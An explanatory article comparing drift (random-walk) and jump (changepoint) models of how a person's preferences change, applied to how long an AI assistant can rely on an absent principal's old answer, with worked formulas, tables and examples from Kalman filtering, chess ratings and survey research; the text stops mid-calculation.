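# Drift and jump models of preference change, and how fast to distrust an old estimate of what someone wants

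## Acting on an old estimate of what someone wants

Drift models and jump models describe mathematically how a person's preferences change over time. In a drift model, a preference changes slightly all the time, while in a jump model it stays the same until it changes abruptly, after which the old preference is no guide to the new one. Engineers and statisticians developed both for other purposes, such as navigation and the inspection of factory output. Both apply to the problem of how long to rely on a person's old answer when acting for them without being able to ask again.

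In the law of agency, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, whose consent can lapse without anyone withdrawing it. Under the American rules in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent's authority may end when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". An agent can apply that test fairly easily when there is news of the principal, but it is much harder to apply when months have passed without any.

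An AI assistant learns in January how its principal ranks two options, A and B, which could be two flats or two pension funds. The preference is measured on a scale where zero means indifference, positive numbers favour A and negative numbers favour B. The principal's answer is 2, so the assistant's estimate, meaning its best judgement of what the principal wants, made at a known date, is also 2. The principal then becomes unreachable, and the assistant must still choose. The margin, m, is how strongly the principal preferred the chosen option when last asked, so m = 2. If the answer had been −2, the assistant would choose B, again with a margin of 2. The absence, t, is the time since the assistant last learned anything about the principal's wishes. The units of the scale are arbitrary, and only the size of the margin relative to the uncertainty will matter.

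Much work on AI leaves out t. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that existing alignment methods unrealistically treat human preferences as static. They also worry that an AI system may change what its users want, but this is much less of a concern while the principal is out of contact. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) allows for change by distinguishing the user's preferences from the agent's memory of them, which the agent revises as feedback comes in. An absent principal sends no feedback, so the agent can't update its memory.

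Drift and jump models do not cover the case where the principal's preference is stable but the situation is new, as when a third option appears that nobody mentioned in January.

### The confidence curve

The confidence curve gives the probability that acting on the old estimate is still right, as a function of the length of the absence. The curve has two versions because what counts as "right" depends on the kind of choice the assistant faces. Here x(t) is the principal's actual preference after an absence of length t.

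In a choice between two options, the assistant needs only the sign of the preference. A remains the right choice as long as x(t) is above zero, whether it stands at 2, at 0.1 or at 10. The sign version of the curve is therefore

C(t) = P(x(t) > 0).

Other choices come from a range: how much to spend, how warm to keep a house. The assistant then picks an action to match a particular point on the scale, and the action is acceptable only if the preference still lies near that point. The distance that the principal would put up with is the tolerance, w. The tolerance version of the curve is

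C(t) = P(|x(t) − 2| ≤ w).

With a tolerance of 1, the assistant is right while the preference lies between 1 and 3. The same change can leave the assistant right in one version and wrong in the other. If the principal's preference rises from 2 to 5, the case for A over B is stronger, but an amount that suited a preference of 2 no longer fits.

To put numbers on either version, the assistant needs to describe how far the preference may lie from the estimate. The usual measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the scale. The usual shape is the normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve with about two thirds of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

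The cumulative function Φ(z) gives the probability that a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Radboud University's *Cumulative Probabilities of the Standard Normal Distribution* gives Φ(1.53) = 0.9370 and the symmetry Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z). NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution* instead lists the area between 0 and z, so a reader must add one half to get Φ(z).

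Suppose the assistant's belief about the current preference is normal, with mean 2 and variance v. The preference has changed sign only if it lies more than 2 below the mean, which is 2/√v standard deviations. The probability that it has not done so is

P(x(t) > 0) = Φ(m/√v).

For the tolerance version, the preference must lie within w/√v standard deviations on either side, and by the symmetry of Φ the probability is 2Φ(w/√v) − 1. The same uncertainty gives very different levels of confidence in the two cases:

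| Standard deviation of the belief | Variance v | A still preferred (m = 2) | Preference still between 1 and 3 (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | above 0.999 | 0.954 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.683 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.841 | 0.383 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.691 | 0.197 |

A coin toss between A and B would be right half the time, so 0.691 is a good deal weaker than it looks.

### Error in the estimate and change since then

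The variance v has two sources that the assistant should distinguish: error in the original estimate and change in the preference since January. The principal may have been tired in January or misread the question, or the assistant may have misunderstood the answer. The variance from such errors is fully present on the first day and stays constant during the absence, while the variance from change starts at zero and accumulates. More careful questions in January would have reduced the error, but only later information can reduce the uncertainty from change.

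If error and change are independent, their variances add. With v₀ for the variance of the error and v₁ for the variance of the change, the confidence that A is still right becomes Φ(m/√(v₀ + v₁)). If the January answer is exact, v₀ is zero and the curve starts at 1. If m is 2 and the answer has an error with variance 1, the curve starts at Φ(2), or 0.977. Once later change adds a variance of 3, the total is 4 and confidence falls to Φ(1), or 0.841.

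In real answers the two sources are hard to separate. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 such pairs, and 404 people gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some of those reversals are surely error, since a person who answers the same question differently within one session probably hasn't changed values in between.

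The study also measured a counterpart to the margin, which is how far each repeated pair lay from the point of indifference. The researchers computed this distance from the weight each person gave to each feature of the patients, which they estimated from that person's other answers. Answers were less stable for pairs close to indifference, as Φ(m/√v) would predict. This result cannot show where the variance comes from, because a small margin makes a reversal more likely whether the person answered carelessly or their preference really changed.

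To test whether preferences themselves had changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. Agreement between two sessions' models fell only modestly as the time between the sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). The researchers then split people at the median on how often they reversed their answers and on how stable their models were. In one group of 55, people often reversed their answers while their models stayed comparatively stable, which looks like noise around a fixed preference. In another group of 153, both the answers and the models were unstable. For this group, a model trained on one session's answers made more and more mistakes on later questions in three of the four cases tested, as expected if the estimate was going out of date. But the researchers acknowledge that these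 people may simply have answered more erratically, and they conclude that why someone's answers changed cannot be determined from choices alone. The study also ran over days, whereas an assistant's principal might be away for months.

Engineers who track moving objects face the same difficulty. In *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, Welch and Bishop (1995) distinguish measurement noise, the error in each observation, from process noise, the unpredictable movement of the thing observed. They write that engineers can usually determine measurement noise in advance by taking sample measurements, but that process noise is generally harder to determine because the process cannot be observed directly. Similarly, the assistant could learn how much the principal's answers scatter by asking its question several times in January, in different words. It would learn very little about how fast the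 principal's wishes change between January and June, however many times it asked in January.

### Two assumptions about change

A drift model assumes that a preference changes through many small, independent movements in either direction, which the principal may not notice. These movements only partly cancel, so the preference tends to end up farther from where it began as time passes (the variance grows in proportion to the length of the principal's absence). The idea comes from filtering theory, the study of how to follow a changing quantity through noisy observations, and above all from the filter that Kalman introduced in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960). As Welch and Bishop explain it, the filter alternates between two steps. A time update carries the estimate forward and adds process noise to its variance, and a measurement update then corrects the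 estimate with a new observation. While the principal is away, the assistant has only the time update, so its uncertainty keeps growing. Recommender systems already model tastes this way. *A Collaborative Kalman Filter for Time-Evolving Dyadic Processes* (2015), for example, represents users and products as points that move through a space by Brownian motion, the continuous form of a random walk.

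The jump model assumes that the principal's preference stays at exactly 2 until a change makes that estimate useless, so the only uncertainty is whether the change has happened yet. Two central concepts come from survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as a death or machine failure. The hazard is the chance per unit of time of a jump, given that none has happened yet, and the survival curve gives the probability that no jump has happened so far. The model also draws on change-point statistics, which goes back to E. S. Page's work in the 1950s on inspecting industrial processes. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, give the example of a robot that uses old sensor data to navigate a building where a door may since have closed. They treat the conditions before and after a change as independent, and their method uses each new observation to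 estimate how long ago the last change occurred. An assistant with no new observations can use only the hazard to judge whether the preference has changed.

Research on changing tastes often assumes that preferences jump. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) describes sudden changes at unknown times, with stable periods between them, as a common way to model the problem. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI assistants over six months of simulated conversation, holds each user's preferences constant except when a life event changes them. In its leading example, a user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then wants direct frameworks without ever saying so.

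Such choices are partly a matter of convenience and are weak evidence about people. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on learning under "preference drift", relies mainly on experiments in which some users' preferences flip in an instant, because a flip isolates the mechanism, though it acknowledges that real change is typically gradual. Its title uses "drift" loosely, as machine-learning researchers often do, to cover any change of preference, including jumps. In its test of gradual change, preferences move toward a fixed destination over three rounds of training and then stop, so this test isn't a random walk either.

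Whether the assistant assumes drift or jumps affects when it should stop and ask. If it can postpone the choice or make an effort to reach the principal, it should do so once its confidence falls below a level that depends on how harmful a mistake or a delay would be. Under drift, a wide margin protects against error. Small movements need time to add up to 2, so the assistant can act on the January answer for a while at very little risk. Its first questions should be about the close calls, where the margin was 0.2 and a slight movement is enough to reverse the choice. Under jumps, a wide margin gives no such protection, because a jump wipes out a preference of 2 as completely as one of 0.2. If the hazard is constant, a jump is as likely on the second day as on any later day the old preference survives to, so confidence begins to fall at once for strong and weak preferences alike. An assistant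 that wrongly assumes drift will therefore be too sure of the principal's strong preferences in the first weeks, while one that wrongly assumes jumps may ask early about matters that were never in doubt and wait too long to ask about the close calls.

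## Drift: preferences that move a little all the time

The simplest mathematical form of drift is a random walk. Each day the principal's preference moves up or down by a small random step. The steps average zero, and none depends on the steps before it. After n days the preference is

x = x₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ,

where x₀ is the preference in January and each d is one day's step. Because the steps average zero, the assistant has no reason to move its estimate in either direction, so the estimate stays at 2. Because the steps are independent, the variance after n days is n times that of a single step.

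The drift rate, σ², is the variance that these steps add per unit of time. The running example uses σ² = 1 per year to keep the arithmetic easy, but a real assistant would have to estimate the rate. Each daily step then has a variance of 1/365 and a typical size of about 0.05. Because the steps mostly cancel, the standard deviation after a year is only 1, whereas 365 steps in the same direction would move the preference about 19 units.

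The steps need not be daily. Weekly steps with a variance of 1/52 give the same variance per year. As the steps become smaller and more frequent while the variance per year stays fixed, the walk approaches Brownian motion, which moves at every instant. Drift differs from jumps in that no single step is large enough to dominate the sum. Under that condition, the central limit theorem implies that the total change approaches a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual steps.

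The total variance of the assistant's belief is therefore

V(t) = v₀ + σ²t,

with v₀, as before, for the error in the January answer. Putting V(t) into the two formulas for confidence gives the drift curves:

C(t) = Φ(m/√(v₀ + σ²t)) for a choice between A and B, and

C(t) = 2Φ(w/√(v₀ + σ²t)) − 1 for an action with tolerance w.

If the January answer was exact (v₀ = 0), the assistant's confidence that the principal still prefers A is 97.7% after one year, 84% after four and 69% after sixteen. With a tolerance of 1, the figures are 68%, 38% and 20%.

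These are probabilities of being right on a particular date, and the chance of having been right throughout is lower. Once a drifting preference reaches zero, it is equally likely to be on either side of zero at any later date. The probability that it has crossed zero at some point is therefore twice the probability that it is now negative. After four years there is a 16% chance that the principal prefers B, and a 32% chance that they have preferred B at some time since January. The larger figure matters if the assistant has kept the principal's money in fund A all along.

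### The grace period

When the January answer is exact, the curve for the choice between A and B starts out flat. After one month the standard deviation is 0.29, and the preference would have to move almost seven standard deviations to change sign. The probability of that is about 2 in a trillion. It rises to about 3 in 100,000 after three months and 0.2% after six. For short absences the probability of error is approximately

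1 − C(t) ≈ (σ√t / (m√(2π))) · exp(−m²/(2σ²t)),

and the exponential term shrinks faster than any power of t as t approaches zero. The assistant thus has a grace period during which it can act on the old answer at almost no risk from drift. It shouldn't take 2 in a trillion literally, though. The chance that something abrupt happened to the principal during that month is surely far larger.

The length of the grace period depends on how much confidence the assistant needs. If z is the value at which Φ(z) equals the required confidence (1.645 for 95%), solving for t gives

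t = m²/(z²σ²) − v₀/σ².

With an exact answer, the length grows with the square of the margin. A preference ten times as strong keeps a hundred times as long:

| Margin m | Time until confidence falls to 95% | Confidence after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 days | 0.579 |
| 1 | 4.4 months | 0.841 |
| 2 | 1.5 years | 0.977 |
| 4 | 5.9 years | above 0.999 |

The second term in the formula accounts for the imprecision of the original answer. An error with variance v₀ has the same effect as v₀/σ² extra years of absence, so a January answer with an error variance of 1 is in effect already a year old when the principal gives it. The grace period for a margin of 2 then shrinks from about eighteen months to six. Instead of staying flat at first, confidence starts falling on the first day, at a rate of about five percentage points a year. If the error variance exceeds about 1.5, confidence is below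 95% from the start.

For an action with a tolerance, the grace period grows with the square of the tolerance, and the margin is irrelevant. A tolerance of 1 gives about three months at 95% confidence. An assistant that knows the principal strongly prefers a warm house can go years without asking whether they prefer warm to cold, but it still has to check the thermostat setting fairly soon.

The decline is slow even after the grace period. With an exact answer and a margin of 2, the curve is steepest after sixteen months, when it falls by just under six percentage points a year. At long times the confidence in A is approximately

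C(t) ≈ ½ + 0.4m/(σ√t),

so the assistant must wait four times as long for its advantage over a coin toss to halve. That advantage is 19 percentage points after sixteen years and still about 10 after sixty-four. Under pure drift, an old answer never quite becomes worthless as a guide to which option the principal prefers.

### A working example from chess

Chess federations face a similar problem when a player stops competing. The Elo system, which dates from the early 1960s, gives each player a rating but no measure of how reliable it is. According to the English Chess Federation's *Elo vs Glicko* (2012), the international federation hides inactive players' ratings from its list but keeps them. A player who returns after a long break therefore still has the old rating, with nothing to show how old it is.

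The statistician Mark Glickman invented the Glicko system in the mid-1990s to supply the missing measure. Glickman (1999), in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*, treats ability as a hidden quantity that may change over time and derives a calculation simple enough to rate tens of thousands of players. Each player has a rating and a ratings deviation (RD), which is the standard deviation of the system's belief about the player's strength. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, gives the original rule for the passage of time:

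RD_new = √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350.

This is the drift formula in other symbols. RD² is the variance already present, and c² is the variance that drift adds each rating period. An idle player's rating stays the same while the RD grows.

In Glickman's worked example for Glicko-Boost, a later version, one player's RD rises from 47.5 to 50.9 over one month, while another's rises only from 120.7 to 122.0. Both gain almost the same variance, but this raises the RD less when the estimate was already uncertain.

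The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF, 2025) uses an extension of Glicko with c = 25 and lets the RD widen to at most 120. In its example, a player with an RD of 80 finishes three games, which narrow the RD to 78.17. The RD then widens to √(78.17² + 25²) = 82.07 for the next period, so three games were not enough to offset one period of drift. If this player then stopped competing, the RD would reach 120 after about fourteen periods in all and stay there.

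Skill is only an analogy for preference here. Chess players tend to improve with practice and decline with age, and a game has a result that anyone can check. The chess systems show that the drift rule is practical, but they provide no evidence that people's preferences follow it.

When a new observation arrives, a Kalman filter weighs it against the old estimate by their variances. If the new answer has an error variance of r, its weight is K = V/(V + r). The estimate moves by K times the difference between the new answer and the old estimate, and the variance falls to (1 − K)V. Suppose the principal sends a hasty reply of 0.5, with an error variance of 1. After four years, V is 4 and K is 0.8, so the estimate drops from 2 to 0.8 and the variance falls from 4 to 0.8. After three months, V would have been 0.25 and K 0.2, so the same reply would have moved the estimate only to 1.7. In either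 case, the time since the last observation then restarts from zero, with the new variance as v₀. A check-in makes the belief more precise, but it doesn't always make the assistant more confident in A. In the four-year case, confidence falls from 84% to 81% because the principal now seems closer to indifference.

### How well the premises hold

The formula for V(t) assumes that the steps are independent. If each day's step tends to go in the same direction as the last, fewer of the movements cancel. When the correlation between successive steps is ρ, and it is multiplied by ρ for each further day between steps, the variance over a long period is larger by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 triples the variance, which in the running example lowers confidence after one year from 97.7% to about 88%. An assistant would miss this effect if it extrapolated σ² from daily changes, but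 not if it estimated σ² from changes over whole years.

Online ratings provide some evidence of drift. *Memory effect of the online user preference* (2014) compares the order in which each user rated MovieLens films or Amazon products with shuffled versions of the same sequence. Users stayed with high-quality or low-quality items for longer than chance would predict, and about 28% of their actions belonged to runs of more than ten. The change in quality from one choice to the next was roughly normal with a mean of zero. Both findings fit a random walk, in which each position is close to the last. But they do not establish that the steps are independent, because shuffling the choices tests only whether the choices are independent. Item quality is also only a rough measure of what someone wants.

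Other models make each step depend on the past. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) represents repeated choices between two options with a relative of the "elephant random walk", in which the memory of earlier steps influences the next one. If that influence never fades, the variance can grow faster than linearly with time, and no single value of σ² describes it. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), a user's preference moves towards a recommended item when the experience is better than the user expected and away from it when the experience is worse. Simulated preferences in this model can oscillate, whereas a true random walk has no regular pattern. The paper offers these oscillations as a testable prediction, so they are not yet evidence about real users. Still, an absent principal keeps having experiences, which probably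 affect the direction of the next step.

Unbounded spread is the least plausible assumption over long periods. After a century, the standard deviation in the running example is 10, which would make preferences several times stronger than the original one common. *Memory effect of the online user preference* has to limit its own random walk by redrawing any value outside the rating scale of 1 to 5. A pull back towards a baseline would also cap the variance, because a preference that had moved far away would tend to return.

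A cap on V also stops confidence from falling, so it has to be chosen with care. If the assistant limited V to 4 and kept its estimate at 2, it would remain 84% confident in A whether four years had passed or four hundred. That is reasonable only if the principal's long-run baseline is near 2. If the baseline is unknown, the assistant has no such reason to stop lowering its confidence.

A constant rate assumes that everyone drifts equally fast and that each person drifts equally fast at all times. Glickman tested part of the first assumption in chess. Glicko-Boost lets the monthly increase in variance depend on a player's rating and RD, because stronger players may have more stable abilities. But with the parameter values he fitted to tournament data, players rated 1500 and 2500 who both have an RD of 50 gain almost the same variance, about 339, so a constant would have done nearly as well.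 This result is an average over many players, and two people with the same rating could still drift at very different rates.

*MEMOIR* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, looks for differences between individuals. It scores Amazon reviewers on how much their product categories shift, how much their average rating varies and how often they try new items, then labels the top quarter "high drift" and the bottom quarter "low drift". People probably do differ, but this procedure would still label some people high and others low if everyone drifted at the same underlying rate and the scores varied only by chance. People with stable tastes may also try new items out of curiosity.

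Variation over time within one person is more troublesome, because not all of it accumulates. *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts Using A Component-Based Factorised Latent Approach* (2018) separates small day-to-day variations, caused by temporary factors such as mood, from larger long-term shifts in taste. Mood belongs in v₀, and counting it as drift can greatly inflate the estimate of σ². Suppose that mood alone shifts the principal's answers with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently each day. The difference between answers on consecutive days then has a variance of 0.18. If the assistant attributed all of that variance to drift, it would infer a rate of about 66 per year when the true rate is 1, and its grace period would shrink from eighteen months to about eight days.

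*PEARL* rejects the constant rate. It leaves endless drift out of its experiments as unrealistic, because it holds that preferences settle after a period of transition. The paper gives no data for this claim, though it is plausible for someone who has just moved to a new city or taken up a new interest. If the claim is right, an answer's age matters less than whether the principal gave it during a transition, when it would go out of date quickly, or afterwards, when it might hold for years.

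Glickman also came to doubt that the rate of drift is constant, because ability can change abruptly. *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* (Glickman, 2001) lets the drift variance itself vary at random and applies the model to chess and American football. The related Glicko-2 system, described in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000), allows for sudden surges in skill by widening the uncertainty around a player's rating when results are inconsistent with it. An assistant whose principal is away gets no such results, so it must allow for abrupt change before seeing any sign of it.

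## Jumps: preferences that hold until they abruptly change

In a jump model, the principal's preference can stay at exactly 2 for years and then change to a new value overnight. To use the model, the assistant has to know how often jumps happen and what value the preference takes after one.

The hazard, λ, is the chance of a jump per unit of time. The running example uses λ = 0.1 per year, or one jump every ten years on average. Like the drift rate, this value was chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. After a jump, the new preference is a random draw from the redraw distribution, whatever the old preference was. In the running example, this distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so a redrawn preference is as likely to favour B as A.

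An assistant could base its redraw distribution on the preferences of people who resemble the principal. Fader, Hardie and Huang (2004) use a similar approach in *A Dynamic Changepoint Model for New Product Sales Forecasting*, a marketing paper that models how often households buy a new product. When a household's buying rate changes in their model, its new rate comes from the same distribution that describes rates across all households.

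The survival curve, S(t), is the probability that no jump has happened by time t. To derive it, divide the absence into n short intervals. The chance of a jump in each is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals shrink, this approaches

S(t) = exp(−λt).

In the running example, the January preference survives one year with probability 90%, four years with 67% and sixteen years with 20%.

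If the January answer was exact and no jump has happened, A is certainly still right. If there has been a jump, A is right only when the redrawn preference happens to favour it. With q for the probability of that,

C(t) = S(t) + (1 − S(t))q.

Jumps after the first make no difference, because only the latest redraw counts and every redraw has the same distribution. Here q is one half, so confidence in A is 95% after one year, 84% after four and 60% after sixteen. For an action with a tolerance of 1, q is the chance that the new preference lands between 1 and 3, which is 24%, so confidence over the same periods is 93%, 75% and 39%. If the January answer contained an error with variance v₀, the first term of the formula for A and B becomes S(t)Φ(m/√v₀).

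### No grace period, and no credit for a strong preference

The curve is steepest on the first day, when it falls at a rate of λ(1 − q), or five percentage points a year in the example. After one month the probability of error is already 0.4%. The time until confidence falls to a required level c is

t = (1/λ) ln((1 − q)/(c − q)),

which comes to just over a year for 95%.

When the January answer is exact, the margin does not appear in these formulas. A strong preference may well be harder to dislodge, but the assistant can account for that only by giving strong preferences a lower hazard, which it would need evidence to justify. Halving the hazard only doubles the time until confidence falls to 95%, whereas doubling the margin under drift quadruples it.

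Eventually the curve levels off at q. Suppose q is 0.7 because most people like the principal prefer A. If the assistant needs only 60% confidence, the old answer never expires. If q is instead 0.3, confidence in A falls below one half after about twelve and a half years, and the assistant should then choose B even though it has heard nothing new from the principal. In the drift model, by contrast, the estimate stays at 2, so A always remains the better guess.

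### When the hazard rises or falls

If the hazard is constant, jumps are memoryless, so a preference that has lasted ten years is as likely to change as one formed yesterday. Past answers then can't help the assistant predict the next jump. Agudelo-España, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) note in *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* that with a constant hazard, the time until the next change is independent of everything observed so far.

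For a hazard h(t) that varies with time, the survival curve is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

A common choice is the Weibull form, with h(t) = (k/τ)(t/τ)^(k−1) and S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^k). The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. Whatever the value of k, 37% of preferences survive to time τ. With τ at ten years and q at one half, confidence in A for a preference that was new in January is as follows:

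| Shape of the hazard | After 1 year | After 4 years | After 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 0.864 | 0.766 | 0.641 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 0.952 | 0.835 | 0.601 |
| Rising (k = 2) | 0.995 | 0.926 | 0.539 |

When k is 2, the hazard starts at zero, so the curve starts flat and the assistant has a grace period. The immediate decline comes from the constant hazard, which a jump model need not have.

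In the Weibull model, time runs from when the principal formed the preference, which may be long before January. A preference that has already lasted *a* years survives a further *t* years with probability S(*a* + *t*)/S(*a*). With *k* at 0.5, a new preference has a 73% chance of surviving its first year, while one that has lasted ten years has a 95% chance of surviving the next. An assistant that expects a falling hazard should ask in January how long the principal has felt this way.

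*BLAST* (2025), a paper on detecting changes in streams of images, treats a constant hazard as the natural choice when nobody knows how changes arise. For people there is some evidence, and most of it points to a falling hazard. Fader and colleagues fitted their model to purchases of a new juice drink by the 267 households in a test-market panel that had tried it within six months. A chance of change that declined with experience fitted significantly better than a constant one (p = 0.002). The fitted values imply that a household had a 28% chance of changing its buying rate after the first purchase, 10% after the second and about 3% in the long run. Some of these changes may not be changes in taste, since word of mouth or other outside influences can also alter how often people buy.

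Kuhn (2009), in *Stability and Change in Party Preference*, found a similar pattern in yearly interviews from the Swiss Household Panel between 1999 and 2007. People became less likely to switch parties the longer they had held a preference. By contrast, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2022), in *What makes you change your mind?*, hypothesize that people in a group discussion become more likely to change their minds as the conversation goes on. Their participants were solving a logic puzzle with a correct answer, so this is weak evidence about what people want.

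A group's hazard can fall even if no individual's hazard does. If some people change often and others rarely, the frequent changers leave the "no change yet" group first, and those who remain are steadier on average. Bartels, Box-Steffensmeier and Smidt (2010) built their study of American party identification around separating these lasting differences among people from a true effect of the earlier state. Kuhn's model allows for individual differences, but it measures duration relative to how long the panel had followed each person. Only people who had already switched could score low on this measure, so it may partly pick out habitual switchers. A hazard can also depend on events such as a new job or a divorce, in which case elapsed time is only a rough proxy for what has happened to the principal.

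### A spike and a broad spread

Under drift, the assistant's belief about the current preference is a single bell curve centred on 2. Under jumps, it is a mixture of a spike at exactly 2, with probability S(t), and the redraw distribution, with the remaining probability. After ten years in the running example, the spike's probability is 37%.

The mean of this mixture is 0.37 × 2 + 0.63 × 0, or about 0.74. If an assistant chooses an action to match the mean, and the tolerance is 1, the action suits preferences between −0.26 and 1.74. That range excludes the spike at 2, so the action is right only 23% of the time, compared with 52% for acting as if nothing had changed.

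The problem is worse when the assistant has a good idea of what the new preference would be. Suppose the principal liked the house at 22 degrees but may now want it at 16. If the two are equally likely, the average is 19 degrees, which is wrong in either case. Choosing 19 makes sense only if the principal would mind an error of 3 degrees much less than an error of 6.

### Updating on a surprising answer

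Suppose the principal replies in April, after three months of silence, with an answer of −2, which has an error variance of 1. The assistant must decide whether the preference has jumped or the reply is a poor measurement of an unchanged preference.

The online method of Adams and MacKay keeps track of the run length, r, which is the time since the last changepoint. For each possible run length, the assistant holds a probability and an estimate based only on the answers since that changepoint. When an answer arrives, it works out π(r), the probability density that each run length had assigned to that answer. Either the run then continues and grows by one step, or a jump resets it to zero:

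P(r + 1) ∝ P(r) · π(r) · (1 − H)

P(0) ∝ the sum over all r of P(r) · π(r) · H

H is the hazard function, here the chance of a jump in one step, which can in general depend on the run length. Finally, the assistant divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

With one step per quarter, H is 1 − exp(−0.025), or about 2.5%. If the preference has not changed since January, the reply should be near 2, with a variance of 1. If it has changed, the reply should be near 0, with a variance of 5, because the variance of the redraw distribution adds to the variance of the error in the reply.

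| | Probability before the reply | Density of a reply of −2 | Probability after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump between January and April | 0.975 | 0.00013 | 0.042 |
| Jump between January and April | 0.025 | 0.120 | 0.958 |

The reply is about 900 times as probable after a jump as without one, which outweighs the jump's low prior probability. This evidence raises the probability of a run length of one, since the new run already contains the April reply. A run length of zero would mean another jump just after that reply. With a constant hazard, the probability of that is always 2.5%, whatever the principal answers.

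If there was a jump, the assistant combines the reply with the redraw distribution and estimates the new preference at −1.6. Allowing for both possibilities, the chance that the principal still prefers A is 8%.

By contrast, a Kalman filter with the running example's drift rate gives the same reply a weight of 0.2 after three months, so the estimate moves from 2 to 1.2 and confidence in A is still 99.6%. If the principal kept answering −2 every quarter, the estimate would not turn negative until the third reply, in October. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, illustrate the same delay with an invented share whose average price jumps from $10 to $20. A trader who gives each new price a weight of 0.2 undervalues the share for several days afterwards. A higher weight would shorten the delay but make the estimates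 noisier while the price was stable.

The delay arises because the drift filter never discards anything. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods. A changepoint reset restores the belief the assistant held before it had any answers, while a drift filter keeps the old mean and only increases the variance. After a long, stable history, the old mean can outweigh new data for some time. *Online Change-Point Detection in Linear Regression with Autoregressive Errors* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect "posterior inertia".

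Changepoint detection also reacts less than the filter to small surprises. If the April reply had been 0.5, the probability of a jump would have risen only to 3.3%, and the average estimate would have fallen to about 1.95, compared with 1.7 for the filter. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* expresses this as a changing learning rate, giving each outcome a weight of Ω + (1 − Ω)τ, where Ω is the probability of a changepoint and τ is the relative uncertainty of the old estimate. If the January answer is exact, τ is zero, so a reply of −2 gets a weight of 96% and a reply of 0.5 gets 3%.

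All of this assumes that errors in the replies are normally distributed, but the principal might make a mistake that a normal distribution practically rules out, such as reading the scale backwards. Suppose that one reply in twenty is such a mistake and could fall anywhere in the range of a redrawn preference. The probability of a jump after a reply of −2 then drops from 96% to 33%, and A is still the better guess. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* describes an experiment in which people positioned a shield to block cannonballs. They moved it sharply after an extreme shot when such shots signalled a lasting change of aim, but left it in place when extreme shots were one-offs. When a reply is startling, it makes sense for the assistant to ask the question again.

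### How much a jump destroys

The model's most doubtful premise is that a jump erases all information about the earlier preference. In Kuhn's Swiss data, 867 of the 1,994 people interviewed in all nine years named more than one party. Of these, 69% named only two, and most of that group went back and forth between them more than once. A person's earlier party is therefore a good predictor of their next one, but redrawing the preference from the whole electorate would ignore it.

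Switching back and forth also changes the confidence curve. If every jump takes the principal from A to B or from B to A, the assistant is right whenever the number of jumps is even, and

C(t) = ½(1 + exp(−2λt)).

After four years, confidence is 72%, compared with 84% in the running example. Setting q to zero in the earlier formula would wrongly leave out every return to A and send confidence towards zero. Some of the methods that Duran-Martin and colleagues catalogue allow for such returns by letting data from an earlier period become relevant again.

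A jump may also leave the new preference near the old one. *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning* (Li, Boyd and colleagues, 2020) uses a partial reset, which keeps the old mean after a detected change and widens the variance around it. If one jump moves the principal's preference by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2, the chance that the principal still favours A afterwards is Φ(m/2), which is 84% for a margin of 2 and 54% for a margin of 0.2. A strong preference therefore offers some protection again. The claim that margins are irrelevant holds only if the redraw is independent of the old value and the hazard is the same for strong and weak preferences.

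A jump may affect only some of what the principal wants. Someone choosing a flat may suddenly need a garden while their budget stays the same, and an assistant that threw out everything it learned in January would lose a budget figure that was still correct. Jeong and colleagues' method avoids this in statistical regression. It tracks two groups of parameters and considers all four combinations of keeping or resetting each. Resetting a group discounts its old information without erasing it. An assistant could treat budget, location and garden the same way, each with its own hazard, but without new answers it would have to decide in advance which of them tend to change together.

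## How the two confidence curves differ, and when each says to ask again

The running example's drift rate and hazard are arbitrary, so their two curves are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison sets the hazard so that the two curves pass through the same point. With a margin of 2 and an exact January answer, confidence under drift falls to 90% after 4/1.2816², or 2.44 years. For the jump curve to reach 90% on the same day, with q at one half, the hazard must be

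λ = ln(0.5/0.4)/2.44 ≈ 0.092 per year,

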